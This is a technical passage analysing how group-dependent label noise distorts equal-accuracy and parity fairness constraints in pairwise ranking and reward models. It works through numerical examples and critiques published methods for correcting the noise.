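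Labels from specialised raters may fit neither worldview. Sports videos may really be better than cooking shows on a particular site, while the labels misstate the size of the difference. A developer who suspects this has no reason to treat the categories as equal or to take the labels at face value.

Parity is still used. *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) extends the pairwise version from separate groups to continuous attributes. Its measure is 1 − |τ|, where τ is the rank correlation between an item's position and the attribute. The measure is highest when, across pairs, the item with the higher attribute value ranks above the other as often as below it. With two groups, this condition is pairwise statistical parity.

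### Training to meet the criteria

Narasimhan and colleagues propose two ways to train a model. In constrained optimisation, the developer maximises overall pairwise accuracy while keeping the gaps between chosen cells below a limit. The algorithm alternates between improving the model and raising the penalty on any constraint the model violates. It produces a small set of scoring functions and draws one at random, so the constraints hold on average over the draws but may not hold for each function. In robust optimisation, the developer maximises whichever is lowest, the overall accuracy or one of the chosen cells.

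They compared these methods with several others, including Beutel and colleagues' penalty and a form of reweighting. The reweighting changed how much one category's negative examples counted, so that both categories had the same ratio of positive to negative examples.

| Task | Unconstrained | Reweighting | Beutel and colleagues' penalty | Constrained | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 0.92 (0.28) | 0.92 (0.28) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.86 (0.01) | 0.86 (0.02) |
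| Business search | 0.70 (0.06) | 0.70 (0.06) | 0.69 (0.05) | 0.68 (0.00) | 0.68 (0.07) |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.97 (0.10) | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.95 (0.01) | 0.96 (0.01) | 0.94 (0.02) |
| Finding experts | 0.53 (0.96) | 0.54 (0.90) | 0.55 (0.09) | 0.54 (0.10) | 0.54 (0.14) |
| Crime rates | 0.93 (0.18) | – | 0.91 (0.10) | 0.81 (0.04) | 0.86 (0.04) |

Each cell gives overall pairwise accuracy, with the gap between categories in brackets. For crime rates, the categories are pairs where the area with the larger Black population had the higher crime rate and pairs where it had the lower one.

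In the simulated task, each of 5,000 queries had 11 candidates, one of them relevant, and about a tenth of candidates belonged to a minority category. The unconstrained model ranked a relevant majority item above an irrelevant minority one 98.0% of the time, but ranked a relevant minority item above an irrelevant majority one only 70.5% of the time. Constrained optimisation nearly closed this gap by raising the lower figure and reducing the higher one, but it also lowered overall accuracy by six points.

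Reweighting had no effect there because the researchers had assigned categories independently of relevance, so the ratio of relevant to irrelevant items was already about the same in both. For the Wikipedia comments, the task was to rank toxic comments above harmless ones, and the categories were comments with and without the word "gay". Here the ratios did differ, as annotators had labelled 55% of comments with the word as toxic but only 9% of the others. The unconstrained model too often ranked harmless comments that contained the word above toxic ones that did not. Reweighting cut the gap from 0.10 to 0.014 without lowering overall accuracy, and constrained optimisation cut it to 0.010 but lowered accuracy by one point.

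Reweighting can therefore work well when the disparity comes from an imbalance in the labels, but it can't correct disparities with other causes. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that constrained optimisation also amounts to weighting some kinds of pair more heavily than others. It uses whatever weights meet the criterion, while reweighting fixes them in advance from the label counts.

The expert-finding task was the most extreme case. The unconstrained model ranked female experts above male non-experts 99.1% of the time, but male experts above female non-experts only 2.8% of the time. Its within-category accuracies, 0.57 and 0.53, showed little of this gap. The constraint removed most of the gap and slightly raised overall accuracy, probably because it stopped the model from relying on gender. But on the crime data, the same approach lowered overall accuracy by 12 points.

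Constraining more cells can greatly reduce accuracy. When Narasimhan and colleagues required equality both across and within categories in the simulated task, overall accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.75. They write that all four accuracies fell, but their figures show that the lowest rose from 0.705 to 0.779, while the other three dropped by between 10 and 21 points. Robust optimisation reached an overall accuracy of 0.89, and its larger gap was also 0.05. So most of the 17-point loss arose because the constrained algorithm found a poor solution, not because equality at that level required it.

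None of these experiments varies how often the raters are wrong. In the simulated task, every label is right by construction. The experiments show that developers can bring a model's agreement with the labels to a similar level across categories, sometimes with little trade-off, but they don't test whether this helps when the labels themselves are less accurate for mixed pairs.

### Checking fairness with comparisons alone

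In most of these experiments, the researchers derived each pairwise label from the two items' separate labels, such as toxic or harmless. *Comparative Separation* (Xi, Capak and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting comparisons directly and using them to test whether a model is fair, on the grounds that people often find it easier to say which of two items is better than to grade each one.

Comparative separation requires the model's ordering of a pair to be independent of the two items' groups, given the correct ordering. With two groups, all four cells of the accuracy matrix must be equal, so as a condition on the model it is the same as pairwise equal opportunity. The new result is a proof that, for programs that sort items into two classes, comparative separation is equivalent to equalised odds. A developer could then check a loan program for equalised odds without knowing whether any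 individual applicant repaid, provided that someone can say which applicant in a pair was the better risk.

The proof is short. Take a pair in which one applicant would repay and the other would default. The program orders them correctly only if it approves the first and rejects the second. If it approves 80% of good payers in both groups but rejects 64% of defaulters in group 1 and 56% in group 0, the four accuracies are:

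| Applicant who would repay | Defaulter from group 1 | Defaulter from group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512 | 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.448 |
| Group 0 | 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512 | 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.448 |

The columns differ because the rejection rates do. If all four products are equal, the approval rates for good payers must be equal and so must the rejection rates for defaulters. (The argument fails for a program that approves every defaulter, since all four products are then zero whatever it does with good payers.)

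If both classes and both groups are equally common, the test needs about twice as many pairs as a direct test of equalised odds needs items. Half of all random pairs then contain two items from the same class, such as two applicants who both repaid, and raters cannot choose between them. In simulations with three unfair classifiers, the direct test detected the violation in 48%, 79% and 79% of runs with 1,000 individually labelled items, and the pairwise test detected it in 50%, 73% and 82% of runs with 2,000 pairs. However, a rater who judges 2,000 pairs has to look at 4,000 items, counting repeats, so the method saves effort only if comparing is much easier than grading.

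Xi and colleagues also tried both tests on real records of defendants and credit applicants. Some of the results differ a good deal, although the researchers describe them as consistent. After one form of reweighting, the direct test detected unfairness by sex in the credit data in 13.5% of 1,000 runs, while the comparative test detected it in 35%. This is possibly because the pairs reused the same few hundred applicants, although the test treats every pair as independent. The equivalence holds for the underlying rates, so the two tests can still give different results for the same model when data are limited.

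The larger obstacle for AI outputs is that their quality seldom falls into two classes. Comparative separation can also be calculated for models that give continuous scores, but Xi and colleagues have not proved that the equivalence holds for them. They tested one such model, which predicted the effort required for 284 software tasks. Reweighting reduced an existing measure of unfairness from 0.011 to 0.006, but the share of runs in which the comparative test found a violation fell only from 33.4% to 31.3%. They suggest that the model may have had little bias to begin with, or that the two criteria may not be equivalent for continuous scores.

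Xi and colleagues generated every pair in these tests from existing labels, so the data include no pairwise judgements by people, such as a sports fan judging a cooking show. They list experiments with human raters as future work.

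## Equal-accuracy constraints when labels are unevenly noisy

A parity constraint requires a model to agree with the labels at the same rate in every category. The argument for it assumes that the category with lower measured accuracy really gets worse results from the model, and that closing the gap helps that category. Both assumptions are plausible when labels are equally reliable in every category, but either can be false when raters specialise.

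### A gap that comes from the labels

In a hypothetical example, a company tests a reward model on pairs of programs and pairs of recipes. Each pair has a correct winner, and the model picks it 90% of the time in both categories. The company's raters, mostly programmers, pick the wrong winner in 5% of code pairs and 30% of recipe pairs.

The model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong. Let A be the model's true accuracy and e the flip rate, and suppose that raters err equally often on the pairs the model gets right and the pairs it gets wrong. Then

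measured accuracy = (1 − e)A + e(1 − A)

For code this is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, and for recipes it is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The company sees a gap of 20 points, although the model serves both categories equally well.

The company also cannot close the gap by improving the model on recipes, because even a model that ordered every recipe pair correctly would match only 70% of the labels. Training can equalise the two agreement rates only by lowering the one for code.

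| | Code | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| True accuracy before the constraint | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Measured accuracy before the constraint | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Measured accuracy after equalising | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| True accuracy after equalising | 0.68 | 0.90 |

The constraint makes the model much worse at code and no better at recipes. Even if training made the model perfect on recipes, its true accuracy on code could be no higher than 0.72, or 0.78 if the company tolerated a measured gap of five points.

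When true accuracy, A, is the same in both categories, the false gap equals the difference in flip rates multiplied by (2A − 1), so a more accurate model looks less fair. With these flip rates, the gap is 5 points at an accuracy of 0.6, 20 points at 0.9 and 25 points for a perfect model.

Measured accuracy can also be equal across domains when true accuracy differs. A model with a true accuracy of 0.70 on code and 0.95 on recipes has a measured accuracy of 0.68 on both, so it would pass an audit despite the 25-point gap.

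The constraint works as intended if the flip rate, e, is the same in both categories. The measured gap is then (1 − 2e) times the true gap, so noise shrinks the gap but can't create or reverse it. With a flip rate of 0.30 in both categories, a true gap of 10 points appears as a gap of 4 points.

Real differences in flip rate may be smaller than in the example. If every pair had a right answer, the agreement figures from Lv and colleagues' research reports imply that about 6% of the majority labels on law and 11% of those on the arts were wrong. A model with a true accuracy of 0.90 on both would then show a gap of about four points in measured accuracy, and equalising measured accuracy would cut its true accuracy on law to 0.85.

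### Noise in the training labels

Training on noisy labels can also make a model worse, in which case part of the gap is real. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) added random noise to a reward model's training labels and tested the model on RewardBench, leaving the benchmark's own labels unchanged. Average accuracy fell from 0.843 to 0.804 with 25% noise. With 100% noise the model did little better than chance, so 25% noise presumably means that one label in four was replaced with a random one. In a choice between two outputs, about one label in eight would then be wrong.

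If the test labels were as noisy as the training labels, the accuracy of 0.804 would be measured as about 0.73. The drop would appear to be 11 or 12 points, though the real drop is four. The same amount of noise can also lower accuracy more in some categories than in others. Accuracy on safety questions stayed between 0.743 and 0.895 in every condition except 100% random noise. The researchers suggest that preferences about safety have a clearer signal.

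Choi and colleagues instead constrain the probabilities that a reward model gives to the preferred answers, but these can differ between subjects even when the model orders every pair correctly. A model that fits the programmers' labels well gives the better answer a 95% chance on code and a 70% chance on recipes, because that is how often the raters choose it. The average probability it gives to the labelled winner is therefore 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 on code and 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 on recipes, a gap of 32.5 points.

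Training could close the gap by shrinking the reward differences between code responses until the better response had only a 59% chance of winning. The responses would keep their order, but a typical difference would fall from 2.9 to about 0.36. If the company then trained a language model on these rewards, good code would receive hardly more reward than bad code.

Choi and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks to within a small optimisation error of the chosen tolerance as training runs longer and every group gets more data. They also prove that a language model trained on the constrained rewards is at least about as fair as one trained on unconstrained rewards. Both results concern fairness as measured against the labels, so collecting more recipe pairs from the same programmers makes the measured gap more precise but no closer to the true gap.

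### Noise on cross-category pairs

For pairs that mix sports videos and cooking shows, let S be the model's accuracy when the sports video is better, and C its accuracy when the cooking show is better. Suppose that each side is better equally often, and that raters flip a share e of the labels whichever side is better. Among the pairs where the label names the sports video, a share 1 − e have the right label. In the others the cooking show is really better, and the model matches the label only by making the same mistake. So

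measured S = (1 − e)S + e(1 − C)

measured C = (1 − e)C + e(1 − S)

Noise lowers both measured accuracies by the same amount, so the difference between them is still S − C. With a flip rate of 0.30, true accuracies of 0.90 and 0.70 measure as 0.72 and 0.52, still 20 points apart. An equal-accuracy constraint on the two directions therefore targets a real disparity, even when the labels are very noisy.

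Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.80 on every kind of pair, and raters flip 5% of within-category labels and 30% of cross-category labels. Its measured accuracy is then 0.77 within categories and 0.62 across them. An equal-accuracy constraint on all pairs together would lower within-category accuracy to match the accuracy measured on the noisier cross-category labels. This supports the suggestion by Narasimhan and colleagues to constrain the two kinds of pair separately.

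The gap stays unchanged only if each side is better equally often. Suppose that the sports video is better in 70% of pairs that match one with a cooking show, raters flip 20% of labels in each direction, and the model picks the better item 80% of the time, whichever kind it is. Its measured accuracy is 0.74 when the label names the sports video and 0.58 when it names the cooking show. The model appears to do worse on cooking shows because they are better less often, so flipped labels make up a larger share of the labels that name them.

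Raters who favour one category cause a more serious error. Suppose each side is again better half the time, but raters are wrong on 10% of pairs when the sports video is better and on 40% when the cooking show is. When raters pick the sports video, about 31% of their labels are wrong, compared with 14% when they pick the cooking show. A model whose true accuracy is 0.80 in both cases would score 0.62 on pairs labelled as sports wins and 0.71 on pairs labelled as cooking wins.

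The model seems to treat sports videos unfairly because the raters favour them. A developer could equalise the two accuracy figures, at about 0.66, by adding a constant to every sports score. If the model's score differences are normally distributed, its true accuracy then rises to 0.85 when the sports video is better and falls to 0.75 when the cooking show is better. The constraint therefore gives a model that treated both categories equally a 10-point bias towards the one that raters already preferred.

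### The same problem in classification

Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, examine this problem for classifiers that sort people into two classes. In their model, the chance that a label flips depends only on the person's true class and group. They measure a classifier by its true positive rate (the share of actual positives it classifies as positive) and its false positive rate (the share of actual negatives it classifies as positive).

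Their Theorem 1 concerns two groups that are identical except that one has correct labels and the other has a share e of its labels flipped in both directions. If training forces the measured true positive rates to be equal, the classifier becomes useless, because it calls actual negatives positive as often as actual positives.

This happens because some people labelled positive in the noisy group are really negative, which pulls the measured true positive rate below the actual one. The measured rate in the clean group stays accurate. A classifier that treats the two groups alike has the same actual rates in both, so its measured rates can match only if it can't tell positives from negatives at all. Allowing a small gap between the measured rates barely helps. With equally common classes, 30% of labels flipped in the noisy group and a permitted gap of two points, the classifier's actual true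 and false positive rates must differ by less than seven points.

The researchers then tested the effect on Adult, a dataset of US census records used to predict income. They flipped 30% of the women's labels, left the men's unchanged, and trained one classifier with the constraint and one without.

| | Women, no constraint | Women, equal true positive rates | Men, no constraint | Men, equal true positive rates |
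|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 97.12% | 96.44% | 92.40% | 98.26% |
| False positive rate | 53.35% | 78.11% | 46.81% | 84.32% |
| Accuracy | 91.62% | 88.32% | 80.39% | 72.97% |

Accuracy for men fell by more than seven points even though all their labels were correct. The figures imply that about 89% of the women and 69% of the men were in the positive class. Predicting positive for everyone would therefore have been slightly more accurate for women than the constrained classifier, and less than four points worse for men.

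The numbers fit the theorem poorly, although Wang and colleagues present this result as an example of it. So many women were positives that only about 5% of the women labelled positive were really negative, so the noise hardly lowered their measured true positive rate. Under the paper's noise model, that rate was about 2.5 points above the men's without the constraint and 2.7 points below it with the constraint. A gap that small should not have required such a large change. The researchers also did not run the same constraint on clean labels, which would have shown how much damage it does by itself.

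*Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a system that flags struggling students. An adjustment met the requirement of nearly equal true positive rates by classifying almost everyone as on track. The false positive rate rose from 0.561 to 0.837 for women and from 0.406 to 0.734 for men, so the system would no longer flag many struggling students to their advisers. The paper attributes the difficulty to differences in outcomes between groups, not to wrong labels.

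A later experiment by Wang and colleagues gives better evidence because it includes the missing comparison. They required both rates to match between men and women, and scored the classifiers on clean labels. When the training labels were also clean, the largest gap in either rate was 0.47 points and overall accuracy was 83.76%. With 30% of the women's labels flipped, the gap was 7.23 points and accuracy was 81.36%. But the gap did not grow steadily with the noise. It was 3.91 points at 10% noise, 3.83 at 20% and 5.14 at 40%.

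A reward model has to put some pairs in the wrong order to satisfy a constraint, as in the code example. It can't satisfy one by approving everything, because each pair has only one winner.

Uneven noise in a model's inputs can have the same effect as uneven noise in its labels. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, compares two signals about a person's true class. One is wrong 10% of the time for everyone, and the other is always right for one group and wrong 20% of the time for the other. A rule that follows either signal is wrong 10% of the time overall. If the two groups must have equal true and false positive rates, a rule using the evenly noisy signal can still be wrong only 10% of the time, but a rule using the uneven one has to ignore the signal and is wrong half the time. The 10% rate is an example, and the proof covers any rate below one half.

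The result assumes that the rule has no access to which group a person belongs to. If it did, it could reverse 20% of its answers for the first group, and both groups would have 20% errors. A reward model can usually distinguish code from recipes, so this milder harm is more likely.

### An error in the proofs

Wang and colleagues base their other results on a lemma that connects measured rates to true ones. It states that

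true positive rate = (1 − e) × measured true positive rate + e × measured false positive rate

where e is the share of actual positives with a flipped label. This does not follow from their own noise model. In that model, a flip depends only on a person's true class and group. Once those are known, the noisy label gives no further information about the person's features, or about how the classifier will treat them. The proof may therefore drop the noisy label from its conditions, but it drops the true one. Wang and colleagues justify this by noting that the classifier learned only from noisy labels. But such a classifier can still separate true positives from true negatives, because their features differ.

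One of the paper's examples contradicts the lemma. In it, a quarter of one group's labels are wrong, and a classifier finds 200 of the group's 300 actual positives with no false positives, so its true positive rate is 2/3. Measured against the noisy labels, its true positive rate is 1/2 and its false positive rate is 1/6. From these two rates, the lemma gives 0.75 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 1/6 = 0.42 instead of 2/3.

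The correct relation runs in the opposite direction:

measured true positive rate = q × true positive rate + (1 − q) × false positive rate

Here q is the share of positive labels that are correct. In the example, 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0 = 1/2, as expected. For within-category pairs shown in random order, q is 1 − e, the true positive rate is A and the false positive rate is 1 − A. Substituting these values gives the formula used for code and recipes.

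| Claim by Wang and colleagues | Under their own noise model |
|---|---|
| Theorem 1: equalising measured true positive rates between a clean and a noisy group makes a classifier useless | Holds if the classifier treats both groups alike |
| Theorem 2: if noise is the same in every group, equal measured rates mean equal true rates | Holds if the groups also have the same share of positives |
| Theorem 3: if noise differs, equal measured rates leave a true gap, equal to the difference in flip rates times the difference between the measured true and false positive rates | A gap usually remains, but the formula gives the wrong size and can give the wrong direction |

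The code example shows how inaccurate Theorem 3 can be. After the constraint is applied, the measured true positive rate is 0.66 and the measured false positive rate is 0.34 in both categories. The theorem gives a true gap of 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.08, and the lemma behind it implies that recipes are worse served. The actual gap is 0.22, and code is worse served.

### Correcting the loss and the constraint

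Wang and colleagues' remedy has two parts. The first changes the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. If raters flip a share e of labels in both directions, the corrected loss for one label is

((1 − e) × loss on the recorded label − e × loss on the opposite label) / (1 − 2e)

With a flip rate of 0.30, the loss on the recorded label is multiplied by 1.75 and the loss on the opposite label by −0.75. Averaged over many flips, the sum equals the loss on the correct label, and the proof does not use the lemma. The weights are only 1.06 and −0.06 at a flip rate of 0.05, but they grow as the flip rate e approaches one half, so random variation in the data has a larger effect.

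The second part changes the constraint, so that training equalises estimates of the true rates instead of the measured ones. For within-category pairs, the correct estimate reverses the earlier formula:

A = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

This turns 0.86 and 0.66 back into 0.90 and 0.90, so there is no gap and the constraint doesn't change the model. Wang and colleagues instead use their lemma, which turns 0.86 and 0.66 into 0.82 and 0.56 and so would widen a false gap of 20 points to 26.

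The paper also proposes group-weighted peer loss, which subtracts the loss on a randomly mismatched person and label. When the classes are equally common, this method needs only the sum of a group's two flip rates. Its constraint relies on the same lemma and multiplies by a factor when it should divide by it.

Despite these errors, both methods usually reduced the gap in the experiments. The researchers flipped the training labels at different rates in each group and tested on clean labels. Each table cell gives the largest true gap between groups in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets.

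| Dataset | Ordinary constraint | Corrected loss, known flip rates | Corrected loss, estimated rates | Peer loss, known rates | Peer loss, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 8.36 (76.1%) | 1.46 (81.2%) | 1.39 (76.0%) | 1.18 (77.0%) | 1.69 (75.1%) |
| Arrests, two groups | 2.98 (60.7%) | 0.54 (61.7%) | 0.36 (62.3%) | 1.78 (63.8%) | 1.05 (65.3%) |
| Arrests, four groups | 12.93 (53.7%) | 0.88 (65.7%) | 2.48 (58.8%) | 1.36 (60.3%) | 1.40 (57.6%) |
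| Violent crime | 7.16 (52.2%) | 4.81 (53.1%) | 7.76 (55.4%) | 2.06 (55.6%) | 0.68 (52.7%) |
| German credit | 2.68 (70.5%) | 11.79 (68.5%) | 11.08 (71.5%) | 0.00 (70.0%) | 1.64 (70.5%) |
| Law students | 2.74 (90.2%) | 0.36 (90.3%) | 1.98 (89.9%) | 0.03 (90.3%) | 0.57 (90.3%) |

The gap shrank in 21 of 24 cases. The corrected loss may account for most of the reduction, but the researchers always changed the loss and the constraint together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Some of the small gaps may also come from classifiers that barely distinguish between people. On the German credit data, the peer-loss classifier had 70.0% accuracy and zero gap, the same as approving everyone would give, since 70% of applicants are good risks.

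Both methods made results worse on the Adult data when no noise was added. The gap rose from 0.47 points to 3.51 with the corrected loss and 3.76 with peer loss, and accuracy fell from 83.76% to 76.97% and 81.20%, respectively.

### Estimating the flip rates

To correct a constraint, a developer needs a flip rate for each category, and the correction is sensitive to errors in that rate. If measured accuracy on recipes is 0.66, a flip rate of 0.30 gives an estimated true accuracy of 0.90, while 0.28 gives 0.86 and 0.32 gives 0.94. Estimating a flip rate of 0.30 to within two points takes about 2,000 recipe pairs with trustworthy answers.

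Wang and colleagues estimate flip rates without such answers, using confident learning. They train a first classifier on the noisy labels and look for people whose label it confidently contradicts. The confidence threshold for each class is the average probability the classifier gives that class among people labelled with it. They estimate the flip rate from the share of confident contradictions.

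This method works poorly when raters share a mistake, because the first classifier can learn to predict the same wrong labels. If programmers always prefer the longer recipe, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to pick it too, and few of the wrong labels will look suspicious. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) use the same method in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* to find badly drawn outlines in images. They warn that without independently checked outlines, the estimates may reflect the model's systematic errors.

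If two raters' errors are independent, a developer can instead estimate the flip rate from how often they agree, but this takes more work. Estimating a flip rate of 0.30 to within two percentage points would require roughly 3,700 recipe pairs, each labelled by two raters.

*TripScore* (2025) applies the idea to a system that scores AI-written travel plans. Human annotators agreed with one another on 71.7% of judgements with three possible answers. If errors are independent and the two wrong answers are equally likely, each annotator was right about 84% of the time. The system matched a human label 60.3% of the time, so its true accuracy under the same assumptions was 68.9%.

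As a check, the researchers predicted how often all three annotators should agree and found a value close to the observed 59.0%. The check is weaker than it looks because, if the same three people judged every item, pairwise agreement of 71.7% guarantees that all three agreed at least 57.5% of the time, whatever the cause of their errors. The correction also uses one flip rate for everything, so it can't show whether the system is better on some kinds of trip than on others.

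### When raters and models fail on the same pairs

All of these corrections assume that raters err equally often on the pairs the model gets right and those it gets wrong. That is unlikely for AI outputs, because close pairs are hard for both raters and models. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, while many methods for handling noisy labels assume one error rate for each class.

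Suppose half the recipe pairs are easy and half are hard. The model is right on every easy pair and on 80% of hard ones, while raters flip 10% of the easy labels and 50% of the hard ones. The model's average accuracy is still 0.90 and the average flip rate is still 0.30, but measured accuracy is now 0.70 instead of 0.66. The correction gives (0.70 − 0.30)/0.4 = 1.00, so a model that misorders one recipe pair in ten seems perfect. A developer who trusted this figure would conclude that the model was more accurate on recipes than on code and might penalise it for the difference.

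Without an assumption about where the errors fall, the company can infer much less from the labels. If a model's measured accuracy is 0.66 and the flip rate is 0.30, its true accuracy could be as low as 0.36, if it repeats every rater mistake, or as high as 0.96, if it repeats none. For code, with a measured accuracy of 0.86 and a flip rate of 0.05, the range is 0.81 to 0.91. The company therefore can't tell from its labels and flip rates in which category the model is less accurate. The model is unlikely to repeat nearly all of the raters' mistakes, but if it was trained on the same raters' labels, it will probably repeat at least some.

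Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculate ranges of this kind for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The labels record arrests, so they miss people who reoffend without being caught. In data on COMPAS, one such tool, the rearrest rate was 12 percentage points lower for white defendants than for Black defendants. The researchers ask what would follow if both groups actually reoffended at the same rate and the gap consisted of white reoffenders whom the police never caught.

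The racial disparities in COMPAS's error rates were larger than the arrest data showed under most assumptions about how it had scored those people, but smaller or even reversed under others. A reward model developer could likewise report the range of true accuracy gaps that plausible label-flip rates allow before deciding whether to impose an equal-accuracy constraint.

### Constraints on ranking and preference data

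Most research on fairness with group-dependent noise concerns classification. *GFLC* (2025), for example, corrects labels whose error rates differ between groups before training a fair classifier. Work on rankings usually deals with errors in the records of which group each example belongs to. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) constrains how often a model ranks positives above negatives in each group, and its method kept the smallest disparities of those compared even when these records had 60% to 90% noise. Developers rarely have this problem with AI outputs, because they usually know whether an output is a program or a recipe.

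*A Pre-processing Method for Fairness in Ranking* (2021) treats the pair labels themselves as biased. But it calls them unbiased when they satisfy whichever fairness constraint the developer has chosen, so a label can be biased without being wrong. Under statistical parity, if raters pick the sports video in 60% of mixed pairs, their labels count as biased even if the sports video really is better in 60% of them. If each kind of video is better in half the pairs and raters flip 30% of labels at random, they still pick each kind equally often, so their labels count as unbiased even though 30% are wrong.

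*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) applies a constraint earlier, when a developer combines several raters' labels into one. It proves that as raters are added, the disparity between groups in the combined labels rapidly approaches the disparity in the true labels, if reliable raters compensate for poor ones. That condition holds when 30% of recipe labels are wrong and raters err independently, but fails if most raters share a bias towards sports. The paper's algorithm can then force the combined labels to meet demographic parity, which only makes sense if the groups deserve equal rates.

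The closest test on preference data is by Choi and colleagues, who trained constrained reward models on PRISM, a set of human preferences grouped by rater demographics. They tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. BBQ has its own answer key, so errors in the PRISM labels could not distort the scoring. On questions without enough information to answer, a demographic parity constraint reduced the bias score of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, from 14.73 to 6.81, while accuracy fell slightly, from 63.91% to 63.20%.

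Constraints on human preference labels can therefore do some good in practice. But Choi and colleagues did not measure how often the PRISM labels were wrong in each group, and because BBQ tests for stereotypes, it does not show whether a reward model ranks responses about code as accurately as responses about recipes.

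## Too few labels and unreliable labels

Besides parity constraints, the standard fairness remedies include giving some labels more weight and training a model to improve on whichever category it serves worst. These two methods can help when a category has too few labels, but that doesn't mean they help when its labels are unreliable. Developers can easily confuse the two problems because either can make a model look worse on a category than it is.

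### Code and medicine

Suppose a developer compares models X and Y on code and medicine and wants both subjects to count equally. X's true win rate against Y is 80% on code pairs and 20% on medical pairs, so its average is 50% and the models are tied.

Suppose X's true win rate is 80% on code and 20% on medicine. If the developer has 900 code labels and 100 medical labels, all correct, X appears to win 74% overall. Counting each medical label nine times gives the balanced figure of 50%. If there are instead 500 labels for each subject, and raters flip 30% of the medical ones, X's measured win rate on medicine is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38%, and its average across the two subjects is 59%. Weighting the subjects equally doesn't correct this error, because the label counts are already equal.

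| Labels | X's win rate over all labels | X's win rate after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 900 code, 100 medical, all correct | 74% | 50% |
| 500 code, 500 medical, 30% of medical labels flipped | 59% | 59% |
| 900 code, 100 medical, 30% of medical labels flipped | 76% | 59% |

The tilt arises because random flips pull a win rate towards 50%. With a flip rate of 0.30, a lead or deficit shrinks to 1 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.4 of its true size. X's 30-point deficit on medicine becomes 12 points, while its 30-point lead on code stays the same. Medicine therefore has 40% as much influence on the result as code, although both supply the same number of labels.

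This can put models in the wrong order, because noisy medical labels favour models whose strengths are in code. Suppose model W truly beats Y on 30% of code pairs and 80% of medical pairs. W's true average of 55% is higher than X's, but its measured average is 46%, compared with 59% for X.

Labelling another 10,000 medical pairs in the same way would give a more precise estimate of 38%, which is the wrong figure. Extra labels help if they go to pairs that already have one. If raters err independently, taking the majority of three labels per pair lowers the flip rate from 0.30 to 0.22 and X's average to 56.5%. With 15 labels per pair, the flip rate falls to about 0.05 and the average to 51.5%.

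### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting multiplies a label's contribution to a score or to the training loss. Resampling has a similar effect by repeating labels from the small category or discarding some from the large one. Neither changes the share of labels that are wrong. If 30 of the 100 medical labels are wrong and each medical label counts nine times, the wrong ones have as much influence as 270 labels counted once.

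Large weights also make the result less precise, even when every label is correct. Dividing the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights gives the equivalent number of equally weighted labels. For 900 labels with a weight of 1 and 100 with a weight of 9, this is 1,800² / 9,000 = 360. The 95% interval around X's average is about 4 points either way, compared with 2.5 points for 500 labels on each subject. Flipped labels shrink a deficit to 0.4 of its size, so the developer needs roughly six times as many labels to detect it as reliably. In training, a model may also memorise the few heavily weighted labels. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, warn that giving small groups extra weight can cause this overfitting.

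Counting each medical label 2.5 times (1/0.4) would restore the right order, with X averaging (0.80 + 2.5 × 0.38)/3.5 = 50% and W averaging 53%. But this weight is calculated from the flip rate and can't be worked out from the number of labels. A developer who knows the flip rate can correct the medical win rate directly. Many developers would do the opposite and give noisy labels less weight, which makes the result steadier but more biased. If each medical label counts half, X's average rises to 66%.

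This fits Narasimhan and colleagues' experiments, in which reweighting helped mainly where the labels were imbalanced.

### Comparing one category more often

Developers can also act before they collect any labels by putting items from one category into more comparisons. *Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons* (Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner, 2026) tested this on 400 simulated people in two equal groups. Skill had the same distribution in both groups, but the simulated raters underestimated the skill of one group. The researchers set the bias so that members of the favoured group would win 75% of comparisons against members of the other. In each of 500 rounds, they drew 80 people, paired them at random and picked the winners with the Bradley–Terry model.

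Drawing three times as many people from the undervalued group barely changed the difference in ranking error between the groups. It gave that group better positions near the top with two of the ranking methods. But one of these methods, RankCentrality, did so by pushing members of the group towards both ends of the ranking, and the benefit faded as comparisons accumulated. This is what the medical example would suggest, since each extra comparison repeats the same undervaluation.

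However, comparing the two groups' errors reveals little about whether raters' bias misordered mixed pairs, which contain one person from each group. Each group's error covers every pair that includes one of its members, so a mistake on a mixed pair raises both groups' errors. With 200 people in each group, about two thirds of the pairs in each figure are mixed. The difference between the figures therefore mostly reflects mistakes on pairs within the same group.

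Sampling mattered more when it left some groups with too few comparisons. If earlier winners were more likely to appear in later rounds, the undervalued group got fewer comparisons and its members' ranks became less accurate. Random sampling avoids this problem.

Fairness-Aware PageRank, which divides the total score equally between the groups, was the most accurate method without further adjustment. The simulated groups are equally skilled, so this method benefits from the same assumption as statistical parity. FA*IR moves people up a finished ranking until their group has a set share of the top places. FA*IR combined with a neural-network ranking method had the lowest overall error, but it did not remove the difference in error that arose from favouring earlier winners.

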